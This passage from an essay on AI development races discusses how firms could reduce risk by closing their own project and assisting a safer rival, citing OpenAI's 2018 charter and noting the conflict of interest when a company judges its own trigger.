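A supplier that is really worried about safety should publish the standard a customer must meet, apply it to friends as well as rivals, and resume sales when the customer meets it. If a company refuses to sell a model to a rival on safety grounds but sells it to an equally careless customer in another industry, it is probably protecting its market.

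### Joining a rival

A developer could also help end a race by assisting a rival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

A developer could greatly reduce the risk by closing its own project and helping a safer competitor. In the earlier example of a newcomer with a 10% risk and a rival with a 20% risk, competition raised the average risk to 22.5%. If the rival closed its project and helped the newcomer, the risk would be 10%, or less if the newcomer used the extra time well. This is also the only one of these methods in which a developer halts its own project, which it has every right to do.

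But OpenAI itself decides whether another project is safety-conscious and close enough. It still competes with Anthropic, which leads the field and whose founders hoped to be more careful. OpenAI might answer that Anthropic isn't careful enough or close enough. Nobody outside the company can rule on whether that answer is wrong, because the charter names no one else to decide.

Joining can also benefit the firm that does it. A company that is about to lose could trade its staff and computers for a share of the winner's profits, leaving the public with one fewer competitor and a more powerful leader. Regulators might therefore forbid such a merger. They should view it more favorably if the company asked outside experts to decide when the trigger had been met, took no more than a fair price for what it contributed, and left the combined project under an authority that could still shut it down.
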